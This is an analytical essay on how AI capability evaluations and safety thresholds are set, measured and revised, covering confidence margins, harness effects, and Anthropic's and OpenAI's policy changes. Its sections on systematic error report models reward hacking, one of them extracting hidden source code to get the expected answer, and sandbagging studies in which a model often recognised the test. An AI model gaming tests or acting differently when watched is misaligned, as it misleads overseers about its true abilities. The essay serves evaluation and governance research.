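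A example in dollars shows how much the decision to release or block a model depends on R. Suppose a false block costs $50 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. A false pass does not always lead to disaster, so R is the damage from a disaster multiplied by the chance that releasing an over-threshold model causes one. Suppose the damage is $200 billion, which is within the range OpenAI uses to define severe harm. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, R is $200 million and the developer should block when P is above 20%. At a P of 12%, releasing the model has an expected cost of $24 million and blocking it has an expected cost of $44 million, so the developer should release it. If the chance is 1 in 100, R is $2 billion and the expected cost of release at the same P rises to $240 million, so the developer should block the model.

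Nobody can currently say which of those two chances is right, because, as with the expected deaths from a biological weapon, there are no records of past cases and no good data on would-be attackers. The damage is also very uneven, with most false passes perhaps causing little harm and a few causing nearly all of it. A year without serious harm after a release is therefore weak evidence that R is small.

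The developer also has a reason to underestimate R. It bears most of the loss from a false block, while much of the damage from a false pass would fall on people who never used the product. A false pass can also be harder to undo, because a developer can release a wrongly blocked model a month later but can't recall published weights.

Even with rough numbers, the cost rule helps decide whether to test further. When R is $200 million, the best available decision still has an expected cost of $24 million. A perfect test would remove that cost, so it would be worth up to $24 million. Testing on another 300 tasks would be far from perfect, but it would probably cost a small fraction of that.

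### Errors that more tasks do not cure

The methods in JCGM 106 assume that the laboratory has corrected for known systematic errors. If a scale always reads 10 grams too high, the technician subtracts 10 grams before applying a guard band. People who test AI models know many sources of systematic error but rarely know how much to subtract or add.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the main ones. They push the score in different directions and so lead to different mistakes:

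| Source of error | Effect on the score | Mistake it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The harness is weak or the model has too little computing power to work with | Too low | False pass |
| The model refuses some tasks | Too low | False pass |
| Some tasks are broken and nobody could solve them | Too low | False pass |
| The model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) | Too low | False pass |
| The model gets credit through a shortcut (reward hacking) | Too high | False block |
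| The model saw the answers in training or can look them up (contamination) | Too high | False block |

Broken tasks can change the result. If 25 of the 100 cyberattack tasks cannot be solved because files are missing, the fictional model solved 15 of the 75 solvable tasks, which is exactly 20% rather than 15%.

#### The token budget

A model working on a long task uses tokens as it reasons, runs commands and reads the results, and testers limit the number of tokens, partly to control costs. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute that built the Zero Energy network, tested the effect of this limit on its "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of the same kind. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit.

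A 59% rise would take the fictional model's score from 15 to about 24, well over the cut-off. This is only an illustration, because 59% was the largest gain and the ranges measure progress through a long attack rather than counting short tasks. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the institute ran several of the models only about five times each at the larger budget. But the direction is clear enough, and the institute expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens.

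A larger budget is not always more realistic, since a criminal with a few hundred dollars can't buy as many tokens as a government can. OpenAI recommends matching the budget to the attacker and reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If a model has a 15% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, someone who can afford ten attempts has about an 80% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts help much less if the model fails for the same reason every time, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks.

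#### Counting cheated tasks

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR measures how long human experts take on each of its software tasks, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model with a six-hour time horizon is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert six hours.

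The first estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, and that counting only the legitimate successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. If a developer had set a cut-off of 10 hours, the model would have exceeded it on the first estimate but not on the second.

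The problem was worse for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
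| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these numbers is clearly the right one. Counting a cheat as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The choice is harder in a test of hacking, since finding a hole in the test environment is itself a kind of hacking.

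METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. Using other evidence was reasonable, but the test designed to measure the ability did not establish whether the model was below the threshold.

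#### The harness

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows unusually clearly how much the harness can affect a model's score, though it does not test dangerous abilities. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger thezvi. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% with a "provider adapter", a harness suited to OpenAI's models.

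ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ, using the earlier GPT-6 Astra. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they still fit. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000. The adapter run cost less partly because the model could reuse earlier work.

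With another model, the harness changed which company ranked higher on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI then reported 38.3% with two settings of its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considered such settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the benchmark. He ruled out harnesses custom-made to solve it.

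Chollet's distinction makes sense for comparing models, but it is less useful for deciding whether to deploy one, because an attacker can build a harness for one particular job. OpenAI therefore recommends using a shared set-up to compare models and the strongest credible set-up to find out whether a model has an ability. A developer that uses a comparison score to rule out danger has chosen the wrong test, even if the testers ran it perfectly.

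#### A model that recognises the test

A model could do badly on purpose, or "sandbag", if it worked out that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for this in GPT-5.5. It set tests where the model could tell that doing well might block its deployment or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. If the model did worse than in an otherwise similar test without that threat, it was probably sandbagging.

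OpenAI reports in its safety documentation that GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly in a test that gave it a reason to score below 50%. It was also the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of a related group of tasks.

The model's written reasoning makes this result harder to interpret. In 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to sandbag, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. Apollo found none in the comparison samples, where the model had no such reason. In some cases the model called the task a sandbagging or deception test. The model may have answered honestly because it generally does, or because it realised the testers were checking for dishonesty.

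The International Network's guidance adds that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. A low count of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that the model rarely recognises tests. Apollo's result is still some evidence against sandbagging, and there is no sign that GPT-5.5 hid its abilities. But if a model did hold back consistently, giving it 400 tasks instead of 100 would only produce a more precise estimate of its lowered performance.

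### Why a low score is only a lower bound

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, testers know it can do at least that, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with that harness, budget and set of instructions. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to know when they have brought out a model's best performance.

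Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one benchmark it could exploit only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Statistical analysis of the original 5% could not have predicted this, because a confidence interval describes how the score might vary on other tasks of the same kind under the same conditions, including the same harness.

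The argument is weaker when the danger is misuse by people, because a developer only needs to know what likely attackers could get out of a model, not the most that anyone ever could. The developer can test a version without refusals, retrain the model on dangerous tasks and spend more than most criminals could. If scores then stop rising, a low score is fairly good evidence that ordinary attackers won't do much better. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this can work in principle, provided that the testers are better than the attackers and nobody steals the weights. They doubt that current evaluations meet these conditions, especially against governments with large resources.

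The approach is weaker when the danger comes from the model acting on its own. The model might use abilities that no human tester found, so it is no longer enough for testers to be better than human attackers. Retraining also helps less with abilities beyond those of human experts, because the testers have no correct examples to train the model on.

If scores are still rising when the testers run out of time or money, OpenAI recommends stating plainly that the result is a lower bound. A developer that still has to decide can add an allowance for the gains it expects from better elicitation. This allowance has to come on top of the margin for chance.

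In the earlier example of the EU's Code of Practice, real danger was set at 30 of the 100 tasks. A cut-off of 20 deals well with chance alone, because a model with a true rate of 30% would solve fewer than 20 tasks only about 0.9% of the time. The lower cut-off of 18 allowed for a better harness but was set as if the score were exact. To be 95% sure that the true rate with today's harness is below 18%, the developer can pass a model only if it solves at most 11 tasks, so the model that solved 15 would no longer pass.

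## Should the threshold be fixed in advance?

The fictional developer's cut-off started at 20 tasks and has since dropped to 11 to allow for a better harness and for chance. Each change had a sound technical reason. But if the developer had looked for reasons only after its model scored 15, it could have found equally technical ones for staying at 20, and an outsider would have struggled to tell whether the developer believed them.

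The case for fixing a threshold before testing rests on three premises:

- A rule written before anyone knows what it will cost resists wishful reasoning.
- Outsiders can check whether the developer followed it.
- Rivals and governments that share a threshold can act together when a model crosses it.

The case for leaving room for judgement rests on three others:

- No present test shows clearly that a model has crossed a threshold.
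- Tests named in advance go stale or miss new risks.
- If one developer halts and the others carry on, total risk may not fall.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published the first frontier safety framework and has since moved far from fixed thresholds, explaining why at each step.

### Tests named in advance

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, the company had to have a stated set of safeguards in place, and it would pause development if they were not ready in time. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the day, and ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for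 models several generations away.

Supporters expected such a policy to work partly by creating a deadline. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that policies like Anthropic's make key safeguards urgent and make a pause more likely if those safeguards aren't ready. Its writer did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation.

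The 2023 policy also fixed some details of the testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), these included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found several places where it had not followed its own rules exactly. It had replaced the placeholder tests for autonomous work with others it thought better. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

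Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They support fixing thresholds in advance, because the company could list its departures only because its rules were specific. But within a year its own staff had found better tests than the ones it had named, which is a reason not to fix them.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with an affirmative case (also called a safety case), which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. The argument had to show that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The company reasoned that prespecified tests could miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) into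 a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

The original rule only compares the number of tasks the fictional model solved, 15, with the cut-off of 20. An affirmative case would have to describe those 15 tasks, estimate what a better harness would add, and explain why the model still could not carry out a real intrusion. The developer might fail to make that case with 15 tasks solved but succeed with 22 if eight of them were near-copies of one easy puzzle.

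*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a dispute over who gained power from this change. One participant objected that the final decision now lay with a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized" to deploy. Another replied that the old policy had never specified any test in full detail, and that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would only approve or reject a report. The reply shows that the 2023 rule was looser than its reputation, but it does not fully answer the objection, because approving an argument leaves more room for wishful thinking than reading a score.

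Other developers' fixed thresholds have had the same mixed record. Magic's warning score soon went out of date, but xAI's limit on dishonesty was specific enough that a critic caught the company making an exception to it.

A threshold fixed in advance restrains a developer much less if the developer can rewrite it before it applies. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025, it dropped the commitment to have evaluations ready for the next level, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised were missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one contained thresholds for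 ASL-4. It did, but they were only high-level descriptions.

### The zone of ambiguity

With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also had to decide for the first time what to do when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that someone could try to make something like COVID with the model's help, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as Obsolete reports. Anthropic had not shown that the model gave novices this ability, but it applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low.

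Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but they don't show that the risk is high either. The company therefore supported a large trial in a real biology laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended. Anthropic calls this position between "probably safe" and "clearly dangerous" a "zone of ambiguity".

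Because of this delay, slow trials are better at confirming danger than at ruling it out. Suppose a trial takes nine months and the developer releases a better model every three months. If the old model helped novices a lot, the three newer ones very probably do too, but if it did not help them, that is little evidence about the newer models. A developer that waits for the trial's results before adding safeguards may be several models late.

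The threshold worked inside Anthropic even when it was unclear whether a model had crossed it. The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the line, and when it couldn't, it applied the safeguards. The ambiguity was a much bigger problem for the hope that a crossed threshold would persuade others. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

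Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that he was wrong to imagine a single risk line that a developer would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to convince the world of the danger. Nine months after the May 2025 precaution, he wrote, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

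The claim that no test gives a clear answer is too strong for cybersecurity. A team can safely run a complete cyberattack on its own computers and see within hours whether it worked. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and OpenAI declared the earlier Astra over its Critical threshold without waiting for a long trial. Biology is probably the hardest case, because nobody can safely start a pandemic as a test.

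A different criticism is that developers are more certain than their tests allow. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' policies dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They wrote in their own names but published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. They argue that developers treat a low score as proof that an ability is absent and guard only against the dangers they have thought of.

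Collman and his co-authors use persuasion as their example. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the danger was not yet well enough understood. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had failed to evaluate posed a substantial risk. Collman and his co-authors reply that not understanding a risk is no reason to think it is small. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including an allowance for unknown dangers, and to halt when it exceeds the expected benefits. If the estimate is a guess, they want the company to publish it and improve it.

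This criticism applies to judgement as much as to fixed thresholds, because a committee that relies on the same low score will also miss anything the score fails to reflect. Publishing a number would not fix this, but it would let outsiders see which figure the developer had assumed.

### Wishful reasoning about the measurement

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It kept its ASL-3 protections and replaced the rest with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The roadmap lists public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

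Karnofsky's main argument for the change is that a rule with ruinous consequences distorts the measurements it depends on. People generally understood the next thresholds in the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft of a model's weights. He saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore greatly damage the company and, he thought, bring little public benefit. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", which he felt himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

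His account weakens the claim that rules made in advance resist wishful reasoning, since people can just as easily be wishful about a score. If the cut-off is fixed at 20 and the fictional model solves 21 tasks, the developer can look for two solved tasks to disqualify as shortcuts. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such choices can matter. The developer can also test again. Under the stricter rule, where 13 is the highest passing score, a model with a true solve rate of 20% passes about 5% of the time. That rises to about 13% if the developer can run three fresh sets of tasks and keep the lowest score.

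Part of the remedy is to fix the scoring rules and the number of attempts in advance, along with the threshold, and to have someone other than the developer take the measurement. Karnofsky instead proposes reducing what the developer loses by answering honestly, which also reduces what the developer must do in response to the result.

Karnofsky does credit the old policy with one clear success, Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer forbidden requests. These defences depended on classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Researchers prioritised these largely because the policy required robust protection. Many departments then had to run the classifiers in their products, keep costs down and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Karnofsky believes the company would not have done all this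 without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The effect on security was more mixed. Staff worked hard to limit how fast data could leave the company's network, which makes a very large file of weights difficult to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it distracted from many smaller and duller improvements. For ASL-4, the goals seemed so remote that the choice was between long shots and gradual progress. He concludes that targets motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, and the Roadmap follows that principle.

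This is good advice for managing a safety team, but it isn't a rule for when to stop. If a model would be safe only with security that can keep out state attackers, and nobody can provide that security, any achievable target will leave the model unsafe.

The best recent evidence for relying on judgement rather than a fixed threshold is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI did this despite large, known commercial stakes, and no public cut-off score required it.

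A good cut-off for this problem would also have been hard to write, because a developer would have had to decide in advance how many unauthorised actions to tolerate and how serious they could be.

But nobody outside OpenAI can say what standard the company applied, how far the model fell short of it, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard in November. Outsiders also hear about models that companies held back on judgement, but seldom about models that were approved on judgement and would have failed a fixed rule. The GPT-6.1 Astra case therefore shows that a company can hold back a valuable model without a numerical threshold, but it is little evidence of how reliably a company will do so.

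### When rivals carry on

Anthropic's other reason for dropping the pause was competition. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research and influence the field.

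Whether a halt helps depends on what users do next. In the earlier hypothetical, a model added 40 expected deaths a year when its filters stopped nine out of ten attackers, and 200 when they stopped half. Suppose a careful developer sells the first kind of model, a rival sells the second, and each attracts half of the 2,000 would-be attackers. The two models then add 20 and 100 expected deaths a year, or 120 in all.

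If the careful developer withdraws its model and none of its 1,000 attackers switch to the rival, the total falls to 100. If all of them switch, it rises to 200. Withdrawing the model saves lives only if fewer than 200 of the attackers, or one in five, switch.

The answer changes completely if no rival has a comparable model, because a halt then prevents all the deaths the model would have added until a rival catches up. The calculation also leaves out any effect a halt has on other companies and governments, and much of the disagreement about pausing is about that effect.

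Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI thought a pause could have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. They doubted that a Risk Report admitting an unacceptable risk would get the same reaction. Karnofsky expects that in today's politics, pausing alone would make the company look deluded and encourage its rivals. He also thinks the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw. He accepts that a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has very little confidence that anyone can define them now.

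GovAI researchers were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used an exception, or dropped it openly. An exception based on competition would have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. The researchers preferred the open change, but feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding transparency in return. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability.

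#### Clauses for a rival's release

The old commitment to pause was never unconditional. Developers have included exceptions for rivals from the start, and the exceptions have become broader:

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, for example a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
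| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close rivals can show strong safety measures | Must meet a higher standard, delaying its models if necessary |

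The last row shows that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strict requirements and could relax them if its rivals were careless. It now begins with looser requirements and tightens them if its rivals are careful or far behind. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, which is probably the usual situation, because it would then lean towards going ahead, whereas under the old version it would have leaned towards stopping.

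*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the conditions under which OpenAI would adjust its requirements. The company would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

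Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions to an outsider, because OpenAI could not quietly lower its standard and still claim to follow the policy. The condition about overall risk is much weaker, since a company under pressure to match a rival can nearly always argue that one more model adds little risk. The announcement does not name an outside body that would have to agree.

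#### A broken promise?

These exceptions have not settled whether Anthropic broke a promise in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that it did, and that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. The exception in the old policy was in a footnote, and GovAI researchers note that Anthropic didn't correct the widespread impression that the pause was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. The policy's text left Anthropic free to change course, but people who had trusted their understanding of it had a fair complaint.

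Karnofsky argues that critics should ask whether a revision is good, without assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. He began pushing for this revision in February 2025, and he takes the year it required as evidence that the company can't change its policy whenever it likes. But a commitment matters most when it has become hard to keep, and that is also when the company is most likely to find flaws in its design. Even an honest reviewer inside the company would struggle to tell whether the commitment was flawed or just hard to keep.

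A commenter under Karnofsky's post had expected the weaker commitments and was more upset by what he saw as an evasion of responsibility for getting governments to act. Karnofsky replied that the new policy gives regulators a true message, that companies can't keep the risks low by themselves. He also observed that no government was close to requiring pauses under particular circumstances. The EU's Code of Practice does require the risk to be acceptable before a company goes ahead, but each company decides what counts as acceptable, so the Code doesn't provide the common standard that would make it easier for companies to stop together.

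The hope that rivals will act together on a shared threshold is largely untested. Anthropic can point to some imitation, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies added similar filters for biological weapons. But companies give up much less by adopting these measures than by halting a leading model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only with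 the rest of the industry.

### The threshold for automated AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up the making of better AI. If the process feeds on itself, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner than expected. The company has reworded this threshold repeatedly:

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
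| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower threshold: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Higher threshold: dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, measured in what AI can do and not in how productive researchers are |
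| July 2026 | A doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, and that plausibly comes largely from automated research. Steady or slowing progress doesn't count |

A model could also cross the current threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold of March 2025, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would have obliged the company to write an affirmative case about misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

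A sceptic of self-written rules would predict this timing. In Anthropic's defence, Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year, and the company had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Those reports cover much of what the affirmative case would have included, though they did not have to meet a set standard before work could continue.

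The April rewording settled what "double" means. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because they might still have to wait for computing power.

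The July revision addressed a less obvious case. Suppose that without AI tools, AI progress would have slowed to a threefold increase a year, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find, and that the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have then doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been, since a ninefold increase is two successive threefold increases. But progress is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic argued that such a trend could well stay steady, while the threshold was meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating.

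Both clarifications were reasonable, and Anthropic published them with its reasons. Each also ruled out a reading under which the company would have crossed the threshold earlier. This matters because by November, according to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

#### From "not met" to "met" in three months

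In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the threshold had not been met. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that scores were too near the top to show further improvement, according to Webull. On 2 November, the company said in its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, based on internal estimates and its expectations of future models. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also warned in the prospectus that data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

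Three days later, METR published an outside assessment that put Anthropic's progress at roughly twice its earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). She could make that comparison because the threshold was written down and METR had access to internal data. Other readers could not repeat the comparison in full because Anthropic redacted much of the underlying evidence.

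On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

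Developers have a good reason to act on an expected doubling instead of waiting to measure it. Anthropic has admitted that it did not always notice earlier accelerations promptly, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports. If a doubling shows up in the data only months later, a developer that waits for it will add safeguards too late for the models that needed them. But nobody can check an expectation when the company announces it, so a developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could lower its forecast.

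It is rather unclear what the declaration requires. The policy calls a *model* "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and that label triggers both an outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and the commitments tied to rivals. But Anthropic's declaration was about a *rate of progress*, and the company denied that its newest released model had crossed the threshold. Based on the policy's wording, one could argue that the review and commitments do not apply until a particular model qualifies.

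The old policy would probably have required much more. Its higher research threshold used the same two-years-in-one test, and Karnofsky understood it to require either security against state-backed thieves or a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that threshold or its biological counterpart within two years, and it took less than nine months. The company had thus removed the obligation shortly before it would have applied, which confirms the critics' fear about rules that a developer can rewrite.

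Yet the declaration also fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more honest when honesty has milder consequences for it. Anthropic announced an unwelcome result early, in a document for investors, when it could have waited for more data. Other explanations are possible, since METR had just published its findings and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. One declaration isn't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered most.

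### Between a rule and a judgement

A developer can fix a threshold and still consider evidence that the threshold doesn't capture. One way is to let the threshold determine who has to prove what. Suppose the fictional developer may release a model with its existing safeguards if the model solves 11 tasks or fewer, but must hold a model that solves 12 or more until the developer makes a convincing case for release. The model that solved 15 might still be released unchanged if reviewers agree that the solved tasks are easy and that a better harness adds little. But doubt would count against release, and that rule would have settled the decision across the wide range of scores for which 100 tasks give no clear answer.

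Anthropic's precaution of May 2025 worked this way. The method is only as reliable as whoever decides whether a developer's case is convincing, and in 2025 Anthropic decided that itself. The company now argues that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make such a case and whether it is adequate. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, where the developer chooses how to show that its product is safe but must address certain questions.

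Early-warning levels split one large decision into several smaller ones. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already do this, and Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. The fictional developer might test more thoroughly once a model solves 6 tasks, have stronger filters ready at 9, and hold back any model that solves 12. Nobody has much reason to hide a score of 6 if it only means another week of testing, so early warnings reduce the pressure Karnofsky described.

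Early levels work less well when abilities rise quickly. If one model solves 5 tasks and the next solves 15, the developer passes both early levels and the final one at once. Anthropic went from "not met" to "met" in about three months, which would leave little time to build safeguards that take a year. Also, if the levels trigger too often, staff learn to treat them as a formality.

The remaining approach is to control who may change the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But consultation gives the trust less power than a veto would, and thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees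 together to overrule the trust.

A stricter arrangement would let a developer tighten a threshold alone but require an independent body to approve any loosening. However, a company that can't easily undo a mistake will hesitate to set a strict threshold. The arrangement would also have slowed sensible corrections, such as Anthropic's 2024 decision about autonomous replication. Some of these problems could be avoided by letting the developer loosen a threshold on its own, but only for models it had not yet tested. The fictional developer could then raise its cut-off from 11 to 16 if it had good reasons, but the model that scored 15 would still have to meet the old cut-off.

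## Why an evaluation result goes out of date

A cut-off that nobody may loosen is of little use if the score no longer describes the model. The fictional developer relies on three claims, and each can lapse separately:

- **The measurement:** this model solved 15 of the 100 tasks.
- **The inference:** it cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help.
- **The decision:** releasing it with the existing safeguards is acceptable.

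In the earlier example, a better harness raises the model's score from 15 to 21 two months after release. The original measurement is still accurate, because the model did solve 15 tasks with the old harness. The developer's inference from that score was reasonable at the time but is no longer reliable. The release decision may still be sound if strong filters already block nearly every request for help with break-ins, but not if the developer chose light filters because the model seemed weak at hacking.

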